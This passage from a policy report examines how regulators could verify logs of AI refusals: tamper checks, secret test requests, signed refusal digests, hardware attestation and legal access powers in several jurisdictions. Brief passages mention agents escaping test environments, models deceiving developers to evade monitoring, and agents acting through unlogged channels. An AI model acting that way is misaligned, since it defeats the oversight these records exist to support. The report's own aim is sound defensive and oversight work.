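| Deletes 400 refusals but leaves their attempts | 1,000,000 attempts; 29,600 + 968,000 + 2,000 = 999,600 outcomes | 400 | The rule itself |
| Deletes 400 refusals and their attempts | 999,600 = 29,600 + 968,000 + 2,000 | None | An earlier commitment to the log's contents |
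| Relabels 400 generations as refusals | 1,000,000 = 30,400 + 967,600 + 2,000 | None | Preserved outputs |
| Never logs 400 requests that produced pictures | 999,600 = 30,000 + 967,600 + 2,000 | None | An independent count at a gateway |

The rule catches only the clumsiest of the four. A company that wanted to hide its refusals of satire would delete the attempts as well, and its refusal rate would fall from 3% to 2.96%, too small a change for anyone to notice. A company accused of producing harmful pictures would prefer to relabel them as refusals, which hides the harm and makes the filter appear to block more.

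An *earlier commitment* is a root, preferably with a count of entries, that the company sent to someone else before it had a reason to tamper. Suppose the company sends the regulator the day's root and the number of entries, 2,000,000, at midnight. If it deletes 400 attempts and their 400 outcomes the following weekend, the log shrinks to 1,999,200 entries and its root changes. Kamimura (2026), a related draft from August, requires the verifier to compare the tree's size with the number of events the operator declared when it sealed the batch. But if the company deletes the entries at 11 p.m., an hour before the commitment, the two numbers will match.

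A commitment also exposes relabelling after midnight, but not an entry that the company falsely recorded as "refused" from the start. To detect that, the regulator needs to check the log against the pictures. If an independent party keeps the hash of every picture that leaves the service, it will have 400 hashes for requests that the log shows as refused. The optional field for this hash in Kamimura's format wouldn't help, because a company that falsified the entry would leave it out. A user who kept her picture and her prompt could also show that one entry was false.

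Detecting requests that never reached the log requires a separate count of all requests. A *gateway*, a machine that all requests pass through on their way to the service, can provide this count. If it counts 1,000,000 requests and the log contains 999,600 attempts, 400 are missing. The count would also reveal attempts that the company deleted along with their refusals, but not attempts it relabelled, because relabelling doesn't change the total. The count is useful only if the company can't adjust it, so the company shouldn't run the gateway alone.

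An agent needs several such checkpoints because it acts in several ways. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what groups of agents do, places a separate recorder, called a witness, at each of five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory, and tasks that one agent hands to another. Each witness numbers the events on its channel in order, so if entry 5,017 follows entry 5,015, a reader can see that one is missing. The design assumes that the agent has no unwatched channel. If an engineer has left the agent another way to send an email, the email will not be recorded and there will be no gap in the numbering to reveal it.

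Records from different systems also have to match. Farley's format has an optional reference number that two systems can each calculate from the same details of an action. An investigator could use it to pair a gateway's entries with an agent's and find any entries that appear in only one set of records.

Records can go missing without anyone meaning to hide them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured what happened when several programs wrote to one log at the same time. The log silently lost 9.66% of the records with two programs writing and 31.32% with eight. Some lines were also garbled, and software that read the log skipped damaged lines without warning unless someone had set it to count them. These figures come from one system, and a better-built log would lose far fewer records, but a gap of 400 in a million is small by comparison. A regulator would want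 to see which records were missing before it suspected fraud. The cause is probably technical if the missing records cover 400 random requests from a busy hour, but probably not if they all concern satirical cartoons.

*Agent Flight Recorder* aims to make any change, deletion or reordering of recorded events detectable, and to let outsiders check this without trusting the operator. It explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, so it protects only the events that reach the recorder. Zhao explains that such checks miss an unlogged action because it changes neither the entries that a company signed nor an outsider's checkpoint of those entries. One authentic record of a violation is enough for a regulator to prove that a company broke a rule, provided that the regulator also has a full record of what the company permitted. To conclude that the company never broke the rule, the regulator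 needs independent records that would have shown any violation.

### Secret test requests

The regulator can create some independent records by sending its own requests. It opens ordinary-looking accounts, asks for pictures, and notes the exact wording, the time and the response. Once the company has committed to that day's log, the regulator looks for its requests in it. The log is incomplete if the regulator got a refusal at 10:02 and there is no such entry, and false if the regulator got a picture but the entry shows a refusal. Secret tests can therefore catch all three of the changes that don't violate the completeness rule.

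The company should commit to the log before the regulator reveals its test requests. Otherwise, the company could add the missing entries. The regulator should also search a copy of the log, or use confidential queries, so that the company doesn't learn which accounts were tests.

A modest number of tests is enough to detect a fairly common fault. If the company omits 1% of requests at random, 300 tests give the regulator about a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. Each test has a 0.99 chance of appearing in the log, so the chance that all 300 appear is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 0.049. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, use the same reasoning to check whether a storage company still has a customer's file. If the company has damaged 1% of a file of 10,000 blocks, checking 460 random blocks gives more than a 99% chance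 of finding some damage.

These figures depend on the proportion of records missing and hardly at all on the size of the log. Rare omissions are much harder to find. If the image service left out 400 requests in a million at random, 300 tests would have only about an 11% chance of revealing an omission, and the regulator would need about 7,500 tests to raise that chance to 95%.

| Requests omitted at random | Chance that 300 tests reveal it | Tests needed for about 95% |
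|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 3,000 |
| 0.04% (400 in a million) | 11% | 7,500 |

A dishonest company would probably hide requests on particular subjects rather than at random, which would make the omissions easier to detect. If it hid 400 of its 450 refusals of satire (89%), just two refused test requests for satire would have about a 99% chance of exposing the practice. The regulator should therefore aim many of its tests at the subjects of complaints. It should spread the rest over different subjects and times of day, because tests sent only at three in the morning would miss records that the system loses when it is busy.

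If all 300 tests appear in the log, the regulator can be fairly confident that the company omits less than about 1% of requests of that kind. The regulator learns little from this about other kinds of request.

The calculation also assumes that the company can't recognise the tests. If it spots half of them and logs those carefully, only 150 are useful, and the chance of detecting a 1% omission falls to 78%. If it spots all of them, the chance is zero. A company could spot tests by looking for new accounts, government network addresses or wording that fits a template. To avoid this, the regulator could use old accounts, borrow the wording of real complaints and have people in different places send the requests. It can never be sure that the company didn't recognise the tests, so finding no missing entries is weaker evidence than finding one.

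The method in Ateniese and colleagues applies more directly if the company keeps prompts in a separate store and only their hashes in the log. The regulator can pick 460 hashes at random and ask for the matching prompts. If the company has lost or deleted 1% of its prompts, at least one of the 460 will almost certainly be missing. Ateniese and colleagues warn that random checks are unlikely to find a very small loss, such as a single block, so they add redundant data to the file that lets the owner rebuild a small missing part. Redundant data can restore a prompt that the company stored and then lost, but not a request that it never recorded.

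### Refusal Digests

A company can also publish tests of its own system. Sabey proposes the Refusal Digest, a signed record of attacks that lets outsiders check such tests. For each attack, called a *probe*, the operator sets up a fresh, isolated copy of its agent system, attempts something the system should refuse, and stores the exact refusal message with the complete log of the attempt.

For each probe, the digest also lists the *forbidden events*, the entries that would have appeared in the log if the attack had succeeded. Suppose a probe tells a payroll agent to pay a bonus that nobody approved. The forbidden event might be "payment sent". If the guard worked, the log contains the preparations for the attack but no "payment sent" entry. On her own computer, a reader can verify the signatures, confirm that the forbidden events are absent and recount the refusals.

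A digest can pass these checks even if a guard failed, because it may accurately record the failure. To find out whether the system refused every attack, a reader has to compare the number of refusals with the number of probes.

The absence of a forbidden event from the log is good evidence only if the system reliably records what it does. If the payroll agent paid the bonus through a route that wrote nothing to the log, the entry would be missing even though the payment was made. Random loss of records would have the same effect.

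A dishonest operator could also run the probes once, while its guards worked, and publish the same results every week. To expose this, Sabey gives each run a *seed*, a long number from which the system must calculate details such as the identifiers in the log and the order of independent steps. The attacks stay the same. A reader can repeat the calculation, and the identifiers won't match if the operator has pasted last week's log under a new seed. Sabey also recommends deriving each seed from the previous digest. This links the digests in a chain, so nobody can remove one from the middle unnoticed.

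This prevents simple copying but leaves a larger gap than the draft acknowledges. Because the operator chooses its own seeds, it could run the probes 52 times in one afternoon, with a different seed each time, and publish one digest a week for a year. Chaining the seeds wouldn't prevent this, because the operator can calculate the next seed as soon as it finishes the previous digest, and it writes the dates itself. Registering each digest with a transparency service would show that it existed by a certain day, but not that the operator made it that week.

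The regulator could stop the operator from preparing the log in advance by choosing the seed itself. If it sent a fresh random number on Tuesday morning and required the digest by noon, the operator couldn't have prepared the log on Monday. The run would have to have taken place between the time the seed was sent and the time on the receipt.

Even then, the digest relies on *self-attestation*, meaning the operator vouches for its own result. An operator that holds all the signing keys could write a false log that fits the regulator's seed, or test a copy with strong safeguards while customers used another version. Sabey acknowledges both limits and suggests that later versions could have an independent party run the probes and sign the digest, and could tie the digest to a specific software build.

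Digests and secret tests also check different things. Secret tests can show whether the log of real customers' requests is complete. Sabey's probes can't, because they run on an isolated copy and anyone can read them in advance, so a company can prepare for them. They can show that a guard works under known conditions.

### What hardware attestation adds

Hardware attestation lets a verifier check which software a computer is running. A protected part of the computer measures the software, typically by calculating its hash, and signs the result with a key that the computer's owner can't easily extract. The verifier compares the measurement with the expected value and tells the regulator whether they match. To prevent the owner from replaying an old reply, the verifier can send a random number that the signed reply must include. A regulator's own seed would protect a Refusal Digest in the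 same way.

If the regulator has examined the image service's logging program, attestation can show that the company is running that program and not a modified one that drops every refusal of satire. Protected hardware can also guard the keys used to sign the log. The witnesses in *HANSARD* keep their keys in such hardware, which makes it much harder for the company's staff to sign false entries in a witness's name.

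Attestation is useful evidence about one machine at one moment. Kamimura describes it as a check on whether the environment was trustworthy at that time. A company with 100 servers could attest 99 of them and send the requests it wants to hide to the hundredth. The approved program might also have a bug, or lose entries when several copies write at once. And if the filter gives the program a false label, the program will log that label.

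The regulator could require the company to encrypt the model so that it runs only on attested servers. This would make it much harder to run the model on an unlogged server, as long as the company had no unencrypted copy. An outsider can't readily confirm that no such copy exists, for the same reason nobody could confirm that Everalbum had deleted its face-recognition model. Kamimura's October draft therefore says that attestation and similar methods don't by themselves establish that a company logged every request. These methods would work best alongside an independent count.

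### How mature the tools are

The basic methods are well established. Engineers have used signatures, hash chains and Merkle trees for decades, Certificate Transparency dates from 2013, and RFC 9943 went through the IETF's public review. The formats that apply these methods to refusals are much newer and have had little independent use.

As of 24 October 2026, Kamimura's refusal-events draft had no known outside implementation, and no proceeding had accepted an *evidence pack*, the bundle of entries, receipts and completeness checks that a company would give to an authority. The draft is only months old, so this doesn't show that the format would fail.

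The claims for the completeness rule have also become more modest. In February, AILEX / VeritasChain Standards Organization's *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (2026) described the rule as a pattern "guaranteeing no selective logging". By October, Kamimura had removed any claim of prevention or guarantee from his draft, which now states that the rule can't reveal requests for which nobody registered an attempt. The newer wording is correct, and a regulator should be wary of any product that still carries the older claim.

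Farley's format looks further along, with more than 10,000 downloads a month and eleven implementations on his own list, though eight of the eleven come from his own organisations. The other three are a Microsoft toolkit that reads the records, an Amazon program that evaluates the rules behind the decisions, and a public log run by the Linux Foundation that can timestamp the results. None of the three creates the signed records, so the list shows that large companies are interested, but not that any of them logs its own refusals this way. Sabey's format comes from a working system that regularly tests its own guards. He also publishes sample files, including forged ones that a correct verifier must reject, which makes it easier for others to build a verifier.

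A regulator could start before any of these formats mature. Nightly roots and a count at a gateway need only ordinary software, and secret tests need some accounts and a careful record of the requests sent. The regulator could start the tests without telling the company, but it would need the company's agreement or a legal power to obtain the roots, place the gateway and check the log for its test requests.

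## What the law already lets authorities obtain

Officials need a law that entitles them to a company's refusal records, and hardly any existing laws were written with refusals in mind. How far a law goes depends on whether companies must log refusals, who keeps the log, who may demand it, and what has to happen first. It also depends on whether officials may then read the log themselves or must take what the company sends.

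The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general logging rule, but that rule doesn't apply yet and will cover few of the systems whose refusals people complain about. Since August 2026, the Act has also given strong inspection powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of it.

### What the EU AI Act requires companies to log

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. A general chatbot or image generator is not normally one of them, so the Act does not require the invented image service to log its refusals.

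Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". For most systems it lists no specific events and instead requires logging of whatever is relevant to three purposes: spotting situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or may change substantially, helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale, and helping the deployer supervise its use.

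Suppose an employer uses a hiring tool that runs on another company's language model. The model provider's classifier blocks a mining engineer's CV because it mentions explosives, and the tool leaves her off the shortlist. Article 12 seems to cover this refusal because the tool may be treating applicants unfairly, its provider would want to fix the fault, and the employer can't supervise the tool without knowing which CVs it failed to process. Article 12 probably wouldn't cover the tool's refusal of a request unrelated to hiring, such as writing a poem.

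Article 12's wording covers refusals that have consequences, and the provider first judges which ones do. A provider could log every completed CV ranking but dismiss blocked CVs as technical faults. It is also somewhat unclear whether a deployer may switch the recording off, because the article is about what the system is able to record.

Article 12 sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from cameras. Logs for these systems must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs led to a match, and who verified the results. They don't have to include inputs that led to no match.

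*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks for gaps in a company's compliance with the Act. Its criteria require a log entry to identify the system, the time, the input, the output, the operator and any risk flag. These criteria are based on the researchers' reading of the law. Most of the fields would suit a record of a refusal, but none would show which rule or component caused it.

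The Commission could remove much of the uncertainty without new legislation. It has to issue guidelines on how Articles 8 to 15 apply, and it could include a sentence naming blocked requests and interrupted actions as relevant events. Guidelines don't bind the courts, but most providers would probably follow them.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. In the hiring example, the employer or the tool's provider may have the refusal flag, while the model provider has the classifier's decision. Neither article binds the model provider, because it does not supply the high-risk system. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), who worked with a bank on this kind of system, warn in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that the company that builds the hiring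 tool is responsible for compliance but may not be able to get the evidence from the company that built the model.

Six months is also short compared with the time an investigation can take. The July 2026 amendments, in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), give the AI Office five years to act against an infringement. If the tool drops the engineer in January and somebody notices a pattern in September, the company may already have lawfully deleted the log.

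The amendments also postponed the logging duties, while the powers of the authorities began on schedule.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 74, 75, 75a and 77, on the powers of authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 91 and 92, on enforcement against providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| The ban on systems that make intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
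| Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26(6), for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools | 2 December 2027 |
| The same four articles, for systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

The duties do not apply to high-risk systems already on the market when they begin, unless a system's design later changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 might therefore never need a log. Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

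### Who may open the logs

Article 21 of the EU AI Act requires providers to give an authority "access to" the logs they control if the authority makes a reasoned request. An authority could argue that this means searching the log rather than receiving an extract, but the article doesn't settle how access works. In giving its reasons, the authority also reveals to the provider what it suspects. Article 21 applies only to providers, while deployers have a more general duty to cooperate.

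Article 74 is more explicit about remote access, but for different material. It entitles market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems, where appropriate through a remote interface. Because the article doesn't list logs, an official could have a clear right to search a hiring tool's training data from her desk without an equally clear right to search the records of what the tool did to applicants.

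EU product law also lets the same authorities obtain samples under a cover identity, and Article 74 allows them to do so remotely. This power would suit secret test requests, since for an online service it plausibly includes opening an ordinary account and noting what the service refuses. However, the legislators who wrote it were thinking mostly of goods in shops.

The amended Article 75 determines which authority supervises a system. The AI Office alone supervises a system if its provider, or another company in the same group, also built the general-purpose model inside it. The AI Office also supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions for products under other EU safety laws and for certain uses by police, border authorities, courts and banks. The AI Office would therefore supervise the image service and Grok on X, while a national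 authority would usually supervise an assistant that a shop built on another company's model.

The AI Office's strongest power is in the new Article 75a. During an inspection, which can be remote, its officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine data on any medium, take copies, question staff, and seal records. If officials search the refusal log themselves, they have direct access for as long as the inspection lasts. The AI Office may also appoint outside auditors to help it and order a company to keep any data needed to assess the company's compliance. Such an order would solve the six-month problem if it arrives in time.

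A company that resists can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day. A company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request also risks a fine.

The AI Office can inspect a company's records occasionally, but it has no standing right to read them. It has to tell the company the subject and purpose of an inspection, and it may need a judge's permission to enter premises. It can enter premises only within the EU, while a company's log and engineers may be in California. A remote inspection could get around this, but the article doesn't specify how officials would connect to the company's systems or what the company must do to help.

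More fundamentally, officials may examine only material relevant to the Act. If the AI Office received the complaints about blocked satire, it would have no good ground for opening the log, however strong its inspection powers, because an image generator that refuses to mock a politician breaks no rule in the Act. The same generator might break the Act by failing to refuse a request for an intimate picture of a real person. European law currently gives officials far better reasons to investigate a system for refusing too little than for refusing too much.

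Authorities may use information collected under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act. According to the preamble to the amendments, they can use it in a case under the EU's law on online platforms only if the company agrees. If the AI Office read Grok's refusal records, the Commission might need the company's consent to use them in its other investigation of X.

Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, request information from the market surveillance authority, which obtains it from the company if necessary. The authority must respond without undue delay, and these bodies keep any right they have under other laws to ask the company directly. Through the Article 77 route, a commission looking into the mining engineer's case would depend on the authority to get records from the log, and the company would probably still run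 the search.

The division of work can also cause delays. A national authority that suspects an infringement within the AI Office's remit can ask the Office to step in, and the Office may take up to four months to reply. That is two-thirds of the minimum time a company must keep its logs.

### A ban that depends on refusals

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems designed to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers other systems if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The preamble's examples of safeguards include refusal training, guardrails on prompts, and filters. To be adequate, safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such material.

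For this narrow group of images, whether a provider has broken the law may depend on how well its system refuses requests. The ban covers ordinary image generators, whether or not they are high-risk, but it does not impose a general duty to log refusals. Providers with good safeguards have a reason to keep records that demonstrate them, but those with poor safeguards may prefer to keep none.

The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and that the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The final guidelines would be a good place to explain what evidence of a working safeguard the authorities expect, such as counts of refused and answered requests.

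### General-purpose models and the AI Office's first requests

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which companies use to build chatbots and agents. Providers must document these models, and providers of the most advanced ones must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. No rule requires providers to record each refusal.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider for its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. This could include refusal records, if the provider has any, but the provider would be the one to find and send them. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model through an interface or its source code if the provider's answers are insufficient, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. To get records of past refusals, officials would still depend on Article 91 and the provider's help.

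The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, one set concerned safety, including outside evaluations and monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients of the safety requests at first, but cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic.

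The companies answered, and on 6 November the AI Office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained that the companies had been reporting, as the Act requires, incidents in which agents escaped their test environments, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and still had no overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had taken place in Europe, and which models had caused them.

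Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. If so, compelling them to answer more questions will give officials incomplete information. Access to their logs would have the same limit, unless the logs recorded things that nobody at the company had noticed. Records of halts could at least help officials count the escapes that somebody stopped.

As of 9 November, the AI Office was still analysing the first answers, and Virkkunen described a formal investigation as a possible next step. Three months of enforcement had produced questions and replies but no published finding. That is not slow for a new authority, but it shows how long an inquiry can take when each round begins with a letter. The Commission is also trying to depend less on such replies. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the technology site Heise, reported that the Commission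 is building its own secure test environments to examine models.

### Access to databases and remote viewing

Two laws on online platforms give officials a clearer route into a company's systems than the AI Act does.

Under Article 72 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission may order a very large platform or search engine to provide access to its "databases and algorithms" and to explain them. It may also order the company to retain documents and may appoint outside experts. These powers exist for routine monitoring, so the Commission doesn't need to suspect a breach to use them.

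The new power in the AI Act closely resembles this one, but it lets the AI Office order access to a company's "AI systems" instead of its databases. A refusal log is plainly a database, but a company could argue that it is a record of the AI system and not part of it. The legislators could have prevented this argument by adding "and their logs", but a court might well reject the argument anyway, since the power exists to check compliance.

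If the Commission used Article 72 to open a platform's entire refusal log, and the company could neither filter the results nor close the connection, the Commission would have direct access as defined earlier. It did something similar with other data in January 2025, when it asked X for access to some of its commercial interfaces so that officials could examine content moderation and the spread of posts themselves. But those interfaces return what is on the network, so they wouldn't show what a filter had blocked.

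The Digital Services Act also deals better with the satire problem. The largest platforms must assess risks to freedom of expression, so the Commission would have a reason to examine refusals by a chatbot built into one of them. But the Act again lacks a duty to log refusals. Platforms must record a reason when they restrict a user's post, but this doesn't cover a chatbot that declines to draw a cartoon, because nothing has been posted.

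In Britain, section 100 of the Online Safety Act allows Ofcom to require a company to let it connect remotely to the company's service, or to the equipment the service uses, and view information such as its algorithms operating in real time or the results of a test. Ofcom could use this power to watch a filter handle prompts it had chosen itself, which would be much better than a written answer.

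It is less certain whether Ofcom could read last month's refusals this way. The statute's examples concern watching a system work, but they are only examples, and "equipment" is a broad word that could include the server that stores the log. The power also covers only viewing. An official who can see 30,000 records on a screen but can't copy them would have trouble drawing a proper sample or having a colleague check her work. Ofcom could demand copies with an ordinary information notice, but it would then be relying on the company to supply them.

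Ofcom has other powers that could fill some of this gap. It can inspect premises in the UK, commission a report from a skilled person, and require a company to generate information that doesn't yet exist. But these powers don't amount to a duty to log refusals. The Act requires companies to keep records of their risk assessments and safety measures, but those records are far less detailed than a log of refusals would be. Ofcom may use its powers only for services and harms the Act covers, which is why part of the Grok affair was outside its authority.

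### Reports, audits and demands in the United States

American AI laws rely mainly on companies to report what went wrong. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a report within seventy-two hours to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Both laws shorten the limit to twenty-four hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

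One kind of reportable incident is related to refusals. The definition, quoted by Perez, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer might discover the deception through a halt, but neither law requires developers to log refusals or halts.

The reports are also of limited use to anyone else. Both states exempt them from public records laws and publish only an annual summary. As Perez points out, neither law specifies what the receiving office should do with a report or ensures that its staff could understand one. The office also can't check a report against the company's log.

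Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers, and these could provide more detail than an incident report. Their value for reviewing refusals would depend on whether auditors examine the logs directly and whether state officials can see the evidence or only the auditors' conclusions.

Connecticut is trying a voluntary version in a pilot that runs from 2027 to 2030. The state may approve up to five independent organisations to check whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. Perez notes that these organisations can't compel access from a company that doesn't take part. The results are admissible only in certain private lawsuits over injury or property damage, and the state may not use them in its own enforcement. If one of these organisations found a broken safeguard by reading a participating company's refusal records, the state would still have to establish that fact by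 other means.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still. It is voluntary, and Perez found nothing in it about halting an AI system. The companies that signed it agreed they should have internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further for halts. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a defined incident. The company would then have to preserve the model and its *telemetry*, the data a running system produces about its own operation. Perez found no such duty in the other American proposals he examined. The duty would stop a company from deleting the evidence after an official shutdown, but the company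 can preserve only the telemetry it was already collecting. The duty also wouldn't cover the millions of ordinary refusals that happen without an order.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, can compel a company to produce documents and written answers without waiting for an incident, and it can go to court if the company refuses. It made such demands of AI companies in October 2026. The FTC could ask for refusal records if it suspected that a company had misled customers about its safeguards. The company would still choose how to search for the records, although a false answer could have serious consequences.

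The FTC also has a much older power that looks like direct access. Section 9 of its founding statute, from 1914, gives its agents access "at all reasonable times" to the documentary evidence of a company under investigation, with a right to copy it. In consumer protection cases, however, a later amendment requires the FTC to use written demands. The Supreme Court also read the power narrowly in 1924, when it refused to let the FTC search tobacco companies' correspondence in the hope of finding something. The statute alone therefore did not secure routine access.

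### Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea's main AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the Minister of Science and ICT require data or order an investigation when somebody discovers, suspects, reports or complains of a violation. A complaint alone is enough. But the law doesn't require companies to keep records of refusals, so the minister could demand them only from a company that happened to have them.

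In Vietnam, developers and providers must report serious incidents to the authorities through a single national portal. Perez thinks Vietnam's law assigns responsibility for stopping AI systems more completely than any other national law he examined. The authorities can require a company to suspend, recall or reassess a system, but they first learn what happened from the company.

China is unusual in regulating refusals directly. Its 2024 technical requirements for generative AI services include two sets of test questions. A service should refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The requirements therefore cover excessive as well as insufficient refusal, which no Western law in this comparison measures. However, these are test results, not records of what users encountered. Many questions in the first set concern political speech that would be lawful elsewhere,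 so the method can be used for censorship as easily as for safety.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require a provider that warns, limits or suspends a user for illegal activity to store the records and report the matter. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services require a provider to store records if it limits or stops a service because of a major security threat. Perez found no other law in force that specifies what a company must preserve when it stops a system. The 2023 rules allow officials to inspect services and require providers to cooperate and supply the necessary data and technical support, but they don't describe a standing connection to the log.

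In all of these places the company, or its supplier, holds the log. The table shows what the main laws provide.

| Law | Must companies log refusals? | Who may demand records, and when? | May officials read the log themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Probably, if the refusal has consequences; from December 2027 at the earliest | National authority or AI Office, on a reasoned request | Possibly under Article 21; during an inspection by the AI Office, yes |
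| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No | Commission, to check compliance | No, but they may test the model |
| EU Digital Services Act | No | Commission, for monitoring or investigation | Yes, if it orders access to the database |
| UK Online Safety Act | No | Ofcom, for its online safety work | Possibly, by remote viewing |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No | The company reports after a critical incident | No |
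| FTC Act | No | FTC, during an investigation | Rarely; normally by written demand |
| South Korea's AI law | No | Minister, on suspicion or complaint | Not specified |
| Vietnam's AI law | No | The company reports after a serious incident | Not specified |
| China's 2023 rules | Only when the provider acts against a user for illegal activity | Regulators, during inspections | Not specified |

### What a statute would have to add

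The most obvious gap in the table is the lack of a duty to log. A legislature that wants direct access should start by creating one, even though the power to read the logs is more controversial and will get most of the attention.

Perez proposes giving outside evaluators enforceable rights to inspect AI models, the methods companies use to test them, and *safety cases*, a company's structured arguments that a system is safe. Evaluators could also contest the company's findings and would be entitled to an answer from the supervising authority. Company secrets would remain confidential, but a company couldn't avoid scrutiny just by labelling something sensitive. Unlike the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, Perez's evaluators would have access that the company could not withdraw.

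Perez's proposal is about the evidence for stopping a dangerous system, so its list doesn't mention refusal records. These records would show what a company's safeguards did, while models, test methods and safety cases show what the company expects them to do. A statute would have to add the records by name. Perez also acknowledges that somebody has to oversee the evaluators, but doesn't say how.

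Some of his smaller changes would help with refusals too. A deployer that discovers a serious incident currently has to inform the provider first and then the authorities. Perez would require it to inform both at once, so the provider would have no head start in preparing an explanation. If a deployer had credible evidence that a system should stop, the authority would have to evaluate it and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. An employer who noticed that its hiring tool was dropping mining engineers could then force a decision instead of just filing a complaint. He would also require essential records to be kept where an AI agent can't alter or delete them.

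The core of a statute on refusal records could be quite short:

The owner of a covered system must record every refusal event in the form the authority sets and keep the records for two years. The authority and any auditor it appoints may search and copy the records at any time, without telling the owner before or afterward.

The first sentence would remove the doubt about Article 12 and extend the six-month period. "Owner" would have to include any company that controls part of the log, or the model provider in the hiring example would again not be covered. Two years balances the five years the AI Office has to act against the cost and privacy risk of storing people's requests. A shorter period might be enough for most refusals if the authority could order the company to keep particular records for longer.

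The second sentence would turn occasional inspection into a standing right and keep the company from learning what the authority is looking for. Courts and data protection authorities would examine the phrase "at any time" most closely, because it means the authority needs no incident or suspicion. A legislature could limit this power by letting officials sample records without cause but requiring them to state a reason before identifying a user.

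Covered systems would be difficult to define. The EU's list of high-risk uses is a poor guide because it leaves out the image generators and chatbots that refuse the most requests. The statute would probably need a threshold based on the number of users, plus a rule for agents that can do serious damage even with few users.

A law granting access would also need to give the authority something to enforce when refusals are wrongful. As long as an unjustified refusal breaks no rule, officials who find thousands of them can only report the number. The law could require companies to apply refusal rules consistently and to correct errors they know about. This duty should not let officials decide what an AI system must say when asked, and drafting it with that limit may be harder than drafting the access power.

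Finally, the statute would have to work when the log is held abroad. The AI Office's right to enter premises ends at the EU's borders, and a small country has even less influence over a company that has no office there. A legislature could make access a condition of offering the service in its territory, and require the company to keep a copy of the local records with an independent holder in that territory. Officials could then read the records without travelling abroad or obtaining a foreign court order, although the company could still withdraw the service.

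## Industries in which regulators already read operators' records

Regulators in other industries already have a standing right to read company records, which would be new for AI. Dutch officials have automatically collected records from online casinos since October 2021, and authorities in finance and road haulage have comparable arrangements. None of these schemes covers refusals by AI systems, but they show what happens when an authority tries to read a whole industry's logs.

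### The Dutch control databank

Every company with a Dutch online gambling licence must keep a *control databank*, a separate store of records that the gambling regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, can access directly. The company holds the data, and the decree behind the requirement, published in the Dutch official gazette, Staatsblad (2021), treats the databank as part of the company's own equipment.

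The databank contains each player's deposits, withdrawals, bets and spending limits. Each time the company intervenes because a player may have a gambling problem, an entry is added with the time, the kind of intervention and the reason. These entries are the closest thing in the scheme to refusal records.

The Kansspelautoriteit's *Data model for the remote gambling data safe (the CDB)* (2023) sets out how a record reaches the regulator. The company copies the record from its gambling system as soon as the system creates it, and has 30 minutes to place the copy in the databank. It groups records into batches, closes a batch at least every five minutes, and encrypts each batch with the regulator's public key. Each batch comes with a signed file that includes the hash of the previous signed file and a time from an outside timestamping service. These files form the hash chain described earlier,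 and the regulator collects them as they appear.

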